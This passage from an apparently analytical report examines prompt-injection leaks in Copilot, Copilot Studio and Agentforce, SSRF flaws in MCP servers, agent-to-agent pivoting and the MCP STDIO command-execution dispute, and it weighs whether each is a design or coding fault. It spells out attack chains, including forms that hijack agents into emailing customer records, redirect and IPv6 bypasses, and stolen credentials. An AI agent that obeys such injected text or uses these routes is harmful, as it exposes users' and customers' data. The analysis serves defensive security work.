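*Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes another leak, in a newer product called Copilot Cowork. This agent could email its own user without approval, and the emails could contain external images that sent data to an attacker when the user opened the message. Restricting images in Copilot's chat page would not have prevented this leak unless Microsoft had also applied the restriction to these emails.

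Microsoft had also fixed a similar leak before EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a phishing email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a clickable link. Microsoft fixed the leak in July 2024, and Aim had a working version of EchoLeak six months later.

The timing error in SearchLeak may well have been a coding defect, so these repetitions don't prove that every link in the later attacks was a design flaw. But an attacker could still get instructions to a model with access to private data, and a new mistake in how the software handled the model's output was enough to complete another chain.

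### ShareLeak and the missing account of the patch

Companies use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build their own agents. In November 2025 the security company Capsule Security found that an outsider could take control of one by filling in a public form. diyhaven858's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026), a repost of a VentureBeat article, describes the attack, called ShareLeak. The attacker filled in the form's comment field with text that imitated a system message. Copilot Studio joined the comment directly to the agent's instructions. The agent then looked up customer data in SharePoint and sent it to the attacker through Outlook.

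Some of this could be a coding defect. If the design required Copilot Studio to neutralise imitation system messages, a programmer left out that step and could add it. But neutralising them wouldn't stop a comment that persuaded the model in ordinary language. In Capsule's tests, Microsoft's safety mechanisms marked the request as suspicious, but the data was still sent out. That was a coding mistake if the mechanisms were supposed to block the request, but a design weakness if they were only supposed to raise an alert. Software that watches for leaks of sensitive data didn't intervene either, because the agent was allowed to use Outlook.

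Microsoft deployed a patch on 15 January 2026. The flaw's CVE record, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), classifies it as command injection with a severity score of 7.5, but doesn't describe the repair. We therefore can't tell whether Microsoft blocked only the reported exploit or a whole attack route.

News reports disagree about whether the patch worked. Claw Times (2026) claims that it did not fully prevent the leak. VentureBeat's headline suggests the same, but the article doesn't support it. The article says that data leaked during Capsule's testing, but doesn't say that Capsule tested the patched version. It also advises companies to look for signs of attack between 24 November and 15 January, which suggests that the known exposure ended with the patch. Hackread's *You can't patch your way out of prompt injection* says instead that the patch closed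 the specific hole, but that agents with permission to use Outlook could still be steered into exposing data. That is plausible for any agent with the same abilities, but it isn't evidence that ShareLeak survived the patch.

### ForcedLeak and the route that stayed open

In September 2025 the security company Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents. An outsider put instructions in a public form for sales enquiries. When an employee asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent collected customer records and put them in the address of an image on a domain that Salesforce still trusted, although its registration had expired. Noma's researchers registered the domain themselves, which cost about five dollars according to an article from the publisher O'Reilly.

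Noma, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), blames weak validation of context, an overly permissive model and a bypass of the Content Security Policy. The expired domain doesn't fit well under design or code. The browser applied the list correctly, and the domain was presumably safe while Salesforce owned it. Someone failed to renew the registration or remove the entry, which Shirey would count as a weakness in operation and management.

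Salesforce could therefore have stopped the demonstrated attack by buying back a domain, without changing its code or design. It did regain the domain, but according to Willison it also corrected its list of permitted domains and then introduced a mechanism called Trusted URLs. SecurityWeek reports that agents are now prevented from sending output to untrusted domains. If Trusted URLs works as described, it closes the route through web addresses for any text the model produces, whereas regaining the domain closed only one exploit.

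Capsule later reported PipeLeak, another attack that used a form to take control of an Agentforce agent. According to diyhaven858's copy of the VentureBeat article, PipeLeak got around the ForcedLeak repair by sending the data in an email with a tool the agent was authorized to use. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, said his team found no limit on how many customer records the agent would send.

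Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that Salesforce has patched this flaw too. According to Claw Times, Salesforce said that it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that agents now ask for human confirmation by default before acting through email. That default partly closes the email route if companies leave it on and employees read what they approve. Paz objects that an agent whose every operation needs approval is "not really an agent". His company sells a competing approach that uses software to check each tool call automatically, but he is right that the default makes the agent less independent.

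### If ordinary code can close every route

Someone could reply that it makes little difference whether we call these faults architectural. Data can leave an agent only through ordinary code, so if the developers close every route, they have stopped the leaks.

This works well for a simple product. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon dealt with a similar leak in its assistant, Amazon Q for Business, by no longer displaying links. That change stops attackers from using a clickable link, whatever notation they write it in, and Amazon could make it without a theory of prompt injection.

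The O'Reilly article extends the idea to agents that take actions. In its example, a deceived agent proposes to pay a $1.2 million invoice, and a short program rejects the payment because it exceeds the $50,000 limit. This check has a definite answer regardless of why the agent proposed the payment, so it avoids the open-ended problem of detecting a disguised instruction.

However, the amount alone shows that a payment breaks the rule. An agent that handles sales enquiries has to write to strangers, so the address alone doesn't show which emails are leaks, as with the sales team's mail tool.

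Developers also have to find every route by which data can leave. Aim's researchers first got data out through SharePoint, in a version of the attack that required the employee to accept an invitation, and kept searching the permitted domains until they found a route through Teams. The list of domains had nearly 30 entries, and some covered every subdomain of a large service. Data can also leave without passing through the user's browser. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes Shadowleak, in which a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent visit the attacker's address from OpenAI's servers, so a rule about images in the user's browser would have had no effect.

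The surest way to cover all the routes is to require every outgoing request to pass through one check. Programmers would write that check in ordinary code, but the requirement would be new, so adding it would change the design. The O'Reilly article presents its checks as an architecture. People who ask for better code may therefore want the same thing as people who ask for a better architecture.

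Whether a vendor calls the fault architectural or an implementation error still affects what it does after the patch. If the vendor thinks EchoLeak was a mistake in a link filter, it will test the filter with other link notations. If it thinks the design was also at fault, it will look for other ways data can leak from Copilot and from every other product that reads outsiders' text. Only the second diagnosis would have given the vendor a reason to examine Bing.

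### What a patch can prove

A patch points to a coding defect if the repaired product still follows its original design and now meets the security policy. Analysts could check this for Anthropic's filesystem server because its code is public. Microsoft marks EchoLeak and ShareLeak as flaws in services that only it hosts, so outsiders can't compare the code before and after the patches. Microsoft also repaired EchoLeak in stages, so a tester whose repeat of the attack failed couldn't safely attribute the failure to a single change.

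Where the fault lies also depends on the policy, S. If S only prohibits Copilot from displaying links to outside domains, a corrected filter meets it, and the fault was in the code. If S requires that outsiders be unable to cause a leak, the corrected filter removes one condition of one attack, and whether the system can meet S remains open.

A failed patch doesn't prove that the design is at fault either, because a programmer may fix the handling of one notation and overlook another. PipeLeak is better evidence of a design flaw. According to Capsule, the attacker didn't have to bypass the control Salesforce added after ForcedLeak. The agent sent the records with an email tool that worked as intended, and until Salesforce changed the default, no control required anyone to confirm that an employee wanted them sent.

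## Does the same mistake in unrelated products show a design flaw?

A patch is evidence about a single product. When unrelated teams keep making the same mistake in different products, the cause may be something they all use. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, made this argument about MCP in 2026. His reports concern server-side request forgery (SSRF).

### Mohiuddin's prediction and the five repairs

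In May, Mohiuddin argued that the problem was structural and predicted that, if so, teams that shared neither code nor an owner would all make the same mistake. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that by October five organisations had fixed SSRF flaws in their MCP servers: Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's interministerial digital directorate (DINUM) and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. Mohiuddin wrote that, with the mistake recurring, his May argument was no longer a guess.

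Google confirms its flaw in an official record. For the other four repairs, Stanciuc relies on Mohiuddin's account. Mohiuddin says JPMorgan's disclosure team confirmed a medium-severity finding and deployed a fix, and that Weaviate now restricts one module's settings to Google's hosts. These claims may well be accurate, since the organisations could easily contradict them, but without an advisory outsiders can't check what each organisation changed. He also reports flaws that remain unresolved in five of the US federal government's MCP servers, one of which deals with Veterans Affairs claims.

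The flaws differ a lot in seriousness. *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026), an article on the Russian site ixbt.com, describes another flaw, in a tool from the security company Rapid7, with a severity score of 2.7 out of 10, compared with 8.0 for Google's.

### The flaw in Google's toolbox

Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases mainly lets agents query databases, but it also has a general-purpose HTTP tool for calling other web services. Google describes the flaw in that tool, CVE-2026-14540, in the CVE Program's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), and credits Mohiuddin with finding it. The toolbox cleaned up the parameters it received from callers, but its HTTP client did not check the IP address it was about to contact or restrict redirects, which are replies that send a client to another address. The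 client is written in Go, whose standard HTTP library follows up to ten redirects in a row unless the programmer supplies a `CheckRedirect` function to stop it, which Google's programmers had not done.

An attack could work like this:

1. An operator sets up a tool that calls one web service and lets the model fill in part of the path.
2. The attacker supplies a path that leads to a page on that service which redirects visitors elsewhere. The attacker can call the tool directly or plant text that makes the model call it.
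3. The toolbox contacts the permitted service, which replies with a redirect to an address inside the operator's network.
4. The HTTP client follows the redirect without checking where it leads.

A likely target is `169.254.169.254`, the address at which cloud providers give a machine information about itself, sometimes including its credentials.

The flaw affects versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. Google assigned the score of 8.0, and the US National Vulnerability Database had not yet assessed the flaw when it published its entry, *CVE-2026-14540* (2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation but judged that attackers could automate the attack.

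Citing GitHub's advisory GHSA-3x3x-8ffg-ghcv, Stanciuc reports that Google fixed the flaw by adding lists of allowed and blocked IP ranges and a guard against DNS rebinding. In DNS rebinding, an attacker who controls a hostname points it to a public address when the server checks it, then to a private one when the server connects. An attacker who swapped xterm's log file for a link exploited the same gap between checking and using.

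Google's decision to clean up parameters suggests that its developers wanted some control over where callers could send requests. If the design required every request to go to the configured service, the HTTP client didn't follow it, and the fault was in the code. If the design required only clean parameters, the code followed it, and the design was underspecified. Google's phrase "baseline input sanitization" and the new controls added in the repair both fit the second reading slightly better. On either reading, Google could fix the toolbox without any change to MCP.

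### JPMorgan's second tool

The JPMorgan case, which Mohiuddin himself reported, is a problem for his argument. The bank's open-source repository contains an MCP server for searching documentation, with two tools that fetch content. One tool checked each domain against a list of permitted ones, while the other fetched any address the caller supplied. Both used MCP, so the protocol evidently did not prevent the bank's programmers from writing the check.

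JPMorgan had adapted the server from a project by AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to Stanciuc, the AWS original never fetched the caller's address. This means JPMorgan did not inherit the flaw from the code it copied, which supports Mohiuddin on one point. But MCP has an architectural flaw only if every server that conforms to it is insecure, and the AWS original appears to conform without having this weakness.

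Mohiuddin could reply that AWS avoided the problem by offering less. An agent that reads web pages for its user has to fetch addresses that nobody listed in advance. But other developers have tried to do this safely. IBM's *Changelog* for its MCP gateway describes blocking private network addresses by default. Another *Changelog*, for a small MCP server built on the download program cURL, describes a stricter method in which the server looks up the hostname, checks the resulting address, then makes cURL connect to that same address, which prevents DNS rebinding. The developers are describing their own products and may be mistaken, but MCP permits both methods.

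MCP's design is therefore underspecified with respect to SSRF, and this may be all that Mohiuddin means by "structural". In June, under the name Anas Mohiuddin Syed, he submitted a draft titled *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's standards. Anyone may submit such a draft. This one is an individual contribution that the IETF has not endorsed, and it expires in December 2026.

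In it, Mohiuddin traces the weaknesses to a specification without binding security requirements. His remedies for SSRF are mostly instructions to programmers. A server must check the IP address at the moment it connects, should refuse redirects by default, and must check each new destination if it follows them. He also wants the operating system or container to limit which addresses a server can reach, in case the programmer's check fails. A developer can do all of this without waiting for a new version of MCP.

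A universal ban on private addresses would be harder to justify, because some companies install MCP servers so that agents can reach internal services. For this reason, IBM warned users that its new default required them to act. The MCP specification could require every server to have a rule about addresses, but each operator would still have to decide which addresses to allow.

### Why independent programmers fail together

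Engineers studied shared mistakes long before MCP. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and the versions run together and vote on each result. The benefit depends on the teams making different mistakes, an assumption Knight and Leveson (1986) tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*.

In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students all worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the task with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted a version only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran every version on a million random inputs.

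The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more versions failed, and on some of them eight did. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been only about 125 such inputs.

Some students had separately made the same reasoning error. Several assumed, for example, that a program can compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is true in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and for some angles the rounding changes the answer.

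A short calculation shows how this can happen without any copying. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. If two teams work separately, the probability that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average and Var the variance, a measure of how much the difficulty varies between inputs. The first term is the rate we would expect if failures were independent. The second is zero only when every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee had published this result in 1985. Suppose half of all teams fail on a difficult 2% of inputs and nobody fails on the rest. Each program fails 1% of the time on average, so independence would predict joint failures on 0.01% of inputs. The true figure is 0.5%, which is fifty times as high.

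Random inputs also understate the danger for security, since an attacker can go directly to the difficult ones.

The 27 versions shared a specification, as MCP servers do, so we can't tell from shared failures alone whether the specification or the task was to blame. But six versions never failed in a million tests. As far as those tests can show, it was possible to follow the specification and get everything right, so the other versions' faults were coding defects, however many students made them. Similarly, some MCP servers resist SSRF, which suggests that the vulnerability in other servers is a coding defect.

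### Four explanations for the recurring flaw

#### A shared specification

The MCP specification doesn't address outgoing requests, which may have led many teams to leave out the check. If so, an explicit rule should make the flaw much rarer. MCP does have an explicit rule for a related attack, in which a malicious web page uses DNS rebinding to contact an MCP server running on the visitor's own computer. The specification requires servers to validate the Origin header, which identifies the website a browser's request came from, so Mohiuddin goes too far when he writes that MCP has no binding security requirements.

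The rule did not protect users of Google's toolbox, who, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-11624* (2026), had no way to validate the origin's host before version 0.25.0. Google, one of Mohiuddin's five organisations, had also neglected a precaution that the specification spelled out. One violation doesn't show that rules are useless, and we would need to compare many servers before and after a new rule to know how much difference it made.

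#### Copied examples

Teams can make the same mistake without sharing code if they learned from the same example. MCP's maintainers publish reference servers, including one that fetches web pages. In August 2025, Hungerford proposed that this server block private addresses by default, with an option to allow them during development. Mohiuddin's draft cites three public discussions of SSRF in a page-fetching server from the same repository. A developer who used that server as a model could easily have left out the check for private addresses too.

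Unrelated teams may also use the same HTTP library, or different libraries with the same defaults. Google's programmers didn't have to write code for their client to follow redirects, because Go's library follows them by default.

Researchers could test this explanation by looking for distinctive details from the reference server in the vulnerable ones, or by comparing servers written before and after the maintainers changed the example. The JPMorgan case counts against simple copying, because JPMorgan's programmers started from code that lacked the flaw.

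#### A hard problem

Some teams tried to block private addresses but mishandled IPv6, the newer format for internet addresses, which can contain an address in the older IPv4 format. For example, `::ffff:127.0.0.1` leads to `127.0.0.1`, the address a computer uses for itself. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42449* (2026) reports that one of the address checks in the n8n-MCP server did not cover IPv6 at all, so an attacker could get past it with this notation. In INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49857* (2026), the developers of auth-fetch-mcp had written an IPv6 check, but a standard component first converted the address to `::ffff:7f00:1`, which the check no longer matched. These are coding defects, because both projects had a control meant to refuse such addresses. As with the students' trouble with cosines, separate programmers got the same difficult case wrong.

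Other teams did little to check the address. The tool in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81093* (2026) checked only that it was a well-formed web address, and mcp-webresearch, in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65056* (2026), checked only its protocol. The proxy in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81091* (2026) didn't check its destination at all, even after a redirect. The difficulty of parsing IPv6 can't explain these omissions. Perhaps the programmers didn't realise that a stranger might influence the address, which is easy to miss when the immediate caller is the company's own agent.

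All of these entries have the label CWE-918, whether the team wrote a faulty control or none at all.

*Otto Support*, by the security company Bishop Fox, describes SSRF in MCP servers as an old web vulnerability "in new packaging". Researchers could check this by comparing MCP servers with older programs that do the same job, such as chat applications that fetch pages to preview links. If the older programs have the flaw just as often, there is little reason to think MCP causes it.

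#### Selective searching

Mohiuddin has written a scanner, mcp-safeguard, that looks for SSRF among other weaknesses. It asks a server to fetch a harmless page, then a page that redirects to a restricted address, and then a cloud provider's internal address. As of June, he had tested it only on servers he built for testing, and he may have found the five flaws in some other way. Even if he did, someone who looks for SSRF will mostly report SSRF, and reports of flaws don't include the servers that passed.

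Other people have found the same weakness, so it isn't limited to the targets he chose. SC Media's *Grafana fixes critical SSRF flaw affecting Grafana MCP servers* reports one that Pillar Security discovered, with a severity score of 9.1. The security company CloudSEK reports that another company, BlueRock Security, analysed over 7,000 MCP servers and found 36.7% vulnerable to SSRF. That figure is second-hand and depends heavily on how BlueRock decided that a server was vulnerable.

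If the figure is roughly right, Mohiuddin's prediction was likely to come true, because a researcher who examined 20 servers at random would find at least five vulnerable ones about 91% of the time. That would hold whether the cause was MCP, a bad example or a difficult problem, so the five reports are almost no help in choosing between them. They are evidence against the flaw coming from one careless team or one piece of shared server code. To learn more from such reports, we need to know how many servers the researcher examined, how many of those fetched addresses at all, and how many of the ones that did were not vulnerable.

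#### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could adapt Knight and Leveson's method by asking many programmers to write the same page-fetching tool. A random half would receive a specification with an explicit rule about addresses. Independently, a random half would receive an example server that omits the address check. If the rule prevented most of the flaws, its absence from the other specification would be largely responsible for them. If the flaws were concentrated among programmers who saw the example, copying would be largely responsible. Similar rates of flaws in all four groups would suggest a hard problem or a widespread habit. The researchers would test every program to avoid the bias of selective searching.

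### Protocol pivoting and trust between agents

Mohiuddin also claims that there is a structural weakness in how agents pass work to each other. In *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a preprint from May, he argues that protocols for agents assume they operate alone, although companies run several together. An agent that reaches its tools through MCP, for instance, may delegate tasks to other agents through Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A). The later IETF draft breaks an attack into four steps:

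1. An injected instruction enters material that an agent is processing.
2. The agent follows it and uses an MCP tool against an internal service.
3. The agent delegates a task to a second agent through A2A, and the second agent gives the request the same trust it gives the first agent.
4. The second agent negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

Suppose the sales team's email agent can delegate work to a finance agent, which ignores strangers but accepts requests from the sales team. A stranger might still get a refund by writing to the email agent, if it passes the message to the finance agent as an ordinary task.

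The five SSRF repairs support only the second of the four steps. Google's record and Stanciuc's article describe only single servers that sent requests to addresses they should have refused. *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* gives the impression that Mohiuddin demonstrated attacks between agents on systems at Google, JPMorgan and the others, but Mohiuddin himself calls movement between protocols an area for further analysis.

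The Russian article also reports an objection from Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec, who considers protocol pivoting essentially a form of prompt injection. Vervier is right about how the attack begins, since the first step is an injected instruction and the attack fails if the model ignores it. The general idea is also older than the name, as *AI agents as attack pivots* (Schneider, 2026) described in March how prompt injection lets an attacker use an agent to move between otherwise separate systems. Mohiuddin acknowledges earlier work on pivoting within MCP and presents the crossing from one protocol to another as his contribution.

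But prompt injection doesn't explain why the second agent obeys. The finance agent would also pay the refund if the attacker had stolen the email agent's credential and sent the request without manipulating any model. Vervier's objection also doesn't apply to the flaw in Google's toolbox, where an attacker could supply the malicious path directly. A company that treated the whole chain as prompt injection might focus on the first agent's model and not examine why the second agent trusts the first.

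Schneider recommends treating each agent as a trust boundary, with limited access and a strong identity. Identity alone would not stop the refund, because the request does come from the email agent. As with the team's mail tool, a valid credential doesn't show who wanted the action. The system would have to either show the finance agent that the request began with a stranger or prevent it from paying refunds on the email agent's request alone.

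We can diagnose this weakness from a single system. If the finance agent is designed to carry out any task the email agent sends, every correct implementation will pay the stranger, and the flaw is architectural. If the design requires proof that an employee approved the refund but a programmer forgot to check for it, the flaw is a coding defect, even if programmers at five other companies made the same mistake.

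## Who is responsible when a protocol works as documented?

Google and JPMorgan repaired their MCP servers without waiting for a new version of the protocol. In April 2026 the security company OX Security argued that Anthropic, which created MCP, had to repair another group of flaws involving the official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries that developers use to build MCP products. Anthropic replied that the SDKs were working as intended. The two companies largely agree about what the code does but disagree about who is responsible for making it safe.

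### How a configured command becomes an attack

The STDIO transport connects a client to a server on the same machine. The client starts the server as a process and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives every program. The client's configuration contains the command that starts each server. For a filesystem server, the command might be `npx`, a tool that downloads and runs JavaScript packages, followed by the package name and the folder the user wants to share.

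The SDK runs whatever command it receives. Particle.news' *Anthropic Stands By MCP STDIO Design That Researchers Say Enables Command Execution* reports that the command runs even if it doesn't start an MCP server. If the configuration contained a command to delete a folder, the client would delete the folder and then fail to connect.

Running a configured command on a laptop gives nobody new power if the owner wrote the configuration, because the owner could have typed the same command into a terminal. The danger comes from products that let someone else set the command. An example is a sales team's email agent that runs on a company server and has a settings page where any user can add tools.

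1. A user chooses to add an MCP server that uses STDIO.
2. In the command field, the user types a command that sends the agent's stored credentials to an outside address.
3. The product saves the command and passes it to the SDK.
4. The SDK runs it with all the product's permissions.
5. The connection fails because the command didn't start an MCP server, but the credentials have already left.

If the settings page has no login, anyone who can reach it can do the same.

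OX also found less direct routes. The alexreed.srht.site blog post *Anthropic Built an RCE Into MCP and Called It "Expected Behavior"* (RCE is remote code execution) lists hidden STDIO configurations that reach a product through an MCP marketplace. Claw Times mentions an attack on the coding tool Windsurf (CVE-2026-30615) that needed no click from the user.

### OX's case against the SDKs

OX published its findings on 15 April 2026. According to Zealynx's *Anthropic MCP SDK Vulnerability (April 2026)*, OX described a systemic vulnerability in the official SDKs for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust that let configuration values flow directly into command execution. On this view, every product built on the SDKs inherits the vulnerability, so Anthropic could protect them all by changing its own code.

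OX's strongest evidence is that the attack worked on real products. In CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026), OX's researchers say they ran commands on six official services of companies with paying customers. Claw Times reports that OX also compromised 9 of the 11 MCP marketplaces it tested and made over 30 disclosures to developers.

OX also found that some developers had tried to protect their products and failed. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that takes OX's side, gives the example of Flowise, a tool for building agents. Flowise filtered the commands users could enter, but the filter didn't work. Such filters are hard to write because a list of harmless-looking programs will probably include `npx` or `python`, which exist to run other code.

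OX's estimates of scale are weaker evidence. It put exposure at about 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 public servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. flyingpenguin gives 73 million downloads for the Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, which add up to roughly OX's download figure. LiteLLM and FastMCP are separate projects that depend on the SDK, so someone who installs either may be counted twice. Automated systems also download the same package many times.

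The number of servers is hard to interpret too. flyingpenguin writes that OX confirmed 7,374 vulnerable servers through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. Zealynx describes about 7,000 public servers built on the official SDKs, which therefore inherit the exposure. This is a weaker claim, because a server that uses the SDK is open to this attack only if an outsider can choose a command that it runs.

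Developers and researchers have obtained CVE identifiers for many of the affected products. The alexreed.srht.site post counts ten from OX's work and four that others had reported over the previous year, in MCP Inspector, LibreChat, WeKnora and Cursor. It attributes all fourteen to one design decision.

### Anthropic's reply

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, more than three months before publishing. Anthropic declined to change the protocol. In the reply quoted by Zealynx, the company called the way STDIO runs commands "a secure default" and said that sanitization (checking and cleaning input) "is the developer's responsibility".

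The feature exists to run configured commands. Terminals, task schedulers and the standard libraries of most programming languages also run whatever command they receive, and nobody considers that a vulnerability in itself. The SDK can't screen out bad commands by first checking whether they start an MCP server, because the only way to find out is to run them. Like the email agent's mail tool, the SDK receives the same request no matter who wanted it. Only the product's developer knows whether a command came from an administrator or from a stranger using a web form.

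The comparison with a terminal is limited, because a programmer who calls a function named "run command" knows what it does, but one who builds a page for adding MCP servers may think of the settings as connection details. For a remote server they are, since the user supplies only a web address. An SDK could make the difference harder to miss by refusing to start any program that the developer hasn't explicitly allowed. Developers could still allow everything, but they would have to do it deliberately. Arce and colleagues recommend the same approach for database queries.

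Anthropic revised its guidance on using STDIO adapters but left the protocol unchanged. According to Claw Times, it made the revision about a week after OX's first report. The new guidance could help developers starting a product, but it came too late for those who had already shipped one.

### Applying the three-way test

Suppose the security policy S is that only a machine's operator may decide which programs run on it. The attacker is anyone else who can use the product's settings page, publish in a marketplace the product reads from, or get text into an agent that can edit its own configuration.

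If the design D is the protocol with its official SDKs, some products that conform to D meet S and others don't. A desktop client that reads commands only from its owner's configuration file meets S, as long as nobody else can change the file. A hosted product can meet S by limiting users to a list of complete commands that the operator has approved. The settings page in the example above follows D just as closely but doesn't meet S. D is therefore underspecified, and OX's word "architectural" is too strong under the definitions used here. Anthropic is right that developers can use STDIO securely, but its SDKs don't require them to.

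If D is the design of a single product, the classification can change. A product designed to let every user enter any command has an architectural vulnerability, because no correct implementation of that design can meet S. If the design lets only administrators enter commands, but a programmer forgets to check whether the user is an administrator, the product has a coding defect. Flowise is harder to classify. Its filter was a coding defect if a better one could have stopped every dangerous command while still letting users add servers freely. If no filter could do both, the fault was in the design.

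OX could defend its verdict by choosing a stricter policy, for example that the SDK must never run a program that isn't an MCP server. No product that uses the current STDIO transport can meet this policy, so the fault would be architectural. But the policy wouldn't protect the products' users, since an attacker could write a malicious MCP server.

### How the CVE programme decides

The CVE programme has rules for cases like this one. It authorises several hundred organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), to assign vulnerability identifiers. Many are vendors that handle flaws in their own products. The programme's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in a product, or a set of conditions that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

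This definition covers faults in design as well as in code. It also means that documenting a behaviour isn't enough to excuse it, because the behaviour may still violate a policy that users reasonably take for granted.

A vendor that is also a CNA usually gets the first chance to assign an identifier for its own product. If the issue is already public and the vendor refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, an organisation that oversees CNAs must make its own decision. Other CNAs should accept a vendor's statement that its product has a vulnerability, but no such rule applies to a vendor's denial. Anthropic's reply alone therefore couldn't settle whether the SDKs should receive an identifier.

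#### Counting a fault in a shared protocol

When several products have the same problem, CNAs have to decide how many identifiers to assign. If the products contain the same vulnerable code, they share one. If a product is vulnerable because it uses another product's functionality or specification, the number depends on whether "there is a secure way of using the functionality or specification". MITRE's older *CVE Counting Rules* applied essentially the same test to libraries, protocols and standards.

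The table compares the current rules with the three-way test.

| Situation | Verdict of the three-way test | CVE identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| The products contain the same faulty code from an SDK | Implementation vulnerability in the SDK | One, shared by all the products |
| Nobody can use the specification securely | Architectural vulnerability in the protocol | One |
| Some products use the specification securely and others don't | Underspecified protocol | One for each vulnerable product |
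| The CNA isn't sure whether a secure way exists | Undecided | One for each vulnerable product |

The fourteen identifiers are therefore poor evidence that the protocol has one architectural fault. If the CNAs had concluded that it did, the rules would have required them to assign a single identifier. Their assigning separate ones suggests that they thought the protocol could be used securely or weren't sure, although some may have considered only the product they were assessing.

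The CVE identifiers aren't evidence that Anthropic is blameless either. The rules count vulnerabilities the same way whether the protocol requires secure use, recommends it or never mentions it, so a CVE record can attribute a mistake to a product even when the protocol made that mistake easy. This problem affects any estimate of the share of design flaws that is based on CVE records.

These rules took effect on 25 August 2026. According to VulDB's *CNA Rules*, the April dispute fell under version 4.1.0, in force since May 2025. The programme's revision history lists a change to its guidance on insecure defaults but none to the counting rule.

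#### Insecure defaults

CSO Online describes the STDIO problem as one of "unsafe defaults", while Anthropic calls the same behaviour a secure default. Under the CVE rules, CNAs should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, particularly if the settings are surprising, poorly documented or directly exploitable. CNAs may make an exception for defaults that are widely known and consistently well documented. They should not blame a product when an authorised user knowingly makes it less secure by changing a well-documented setting. According to the rules, decisions about defaults are more likely to cause disputes than other decisions.

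An insecure default in one of the official SDKs already has a CVE identifier. CIRCL's *CWE-1188* lists CVE-2025-66416, published in December 2025, which affects the MCP Python SDK before version 1.23.0. The SDK had a protection against DNS rebinding but left it off by default for servers that used HTTP, so developers who ran such servers with the default settings were exposed.

STDIO doesn't fit this pattern as well. By default, the SDK has no command to run, and a product becomes vulnerable only when its developer connects the command to something an outsider controls. One could still call the lack of any restriction on commands an insecure default. Anthropic's guidance matters here because the exception applies only to behaviour that is well documented and widely known. A developer could fairly object that the warning was added only in January 2026, so it couldn't have been widely known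 in 2025.

The DNS rebinding case also shows that an SDK's maintainers can be responsible, not just the protocol's designers or the people who build on it. Under the protocol, servers were already supposed to check where a browser's request came from. The SDK's maintainers had written the protection and could turn it on for everyone who installed the next version, so they were the obvious people to do it.

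### Clauses that the SDKs leave out

MCP's specification often recommends protections without requiring them. It uses terms common in internet standards, where MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD a recommendation that implementers may ignore for a good reason, and MAY a free choice. *Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) studied how the official SDKs handled each of the three.

Yang and colleagues counted 275 clauses in the June 2025 specification. Of these, 59 (21.5%) were requirements that always apply, 78 (28.4%) were requirements that apply only in certain conditions, and 138 (50.2%) were recommendations or free choices. They combine the last two groups and call 78.5% of the specification optional. That overstates developers' freedom, because a requirement for servers that use HTTP isn't optional for a developer who builds one.

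They then checked all 275 clauses in ten official SDKs, each for a different programming language.

1. A program lists every function in an SDK and every place where one function calls another, along with the conditions for each call. The format is the same for all ten languages.
2. For each clause, a language model searches this list for relevant functions, reads only those parts of the code and judges whether the SDK implements the clause. If it isn't confident, it searches again and eventually reads the whole SDK.
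3. For each missing clause, a second process based on a language model asks whether an attacker could use the omission to control what a message contains, when someone sends it, or both.

The process found 1,270 omissions in 2,750 checks. The Go SDK had the fewest, with 80, and the PHP SDK had the most, with 211. Reviewers then checked 20 reported omissions and 20 clauses reported as present in each SDK. Overall, 86% of the reported omissions were real, but in the Python SDK only 65% were. The process also missed omissions in 13.5% of the clauses it reported as present.

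#### Do developers skip clauses because they are optional?

Yang and colleagues argue that MCP's designers made most clauses optional to suit many kinds of agent, and that SDK developers then complied with the mandatory core and ignored much of the rest. Of the omissions they report, 995 concern optional clauses and only 275 concern mandatory ones.

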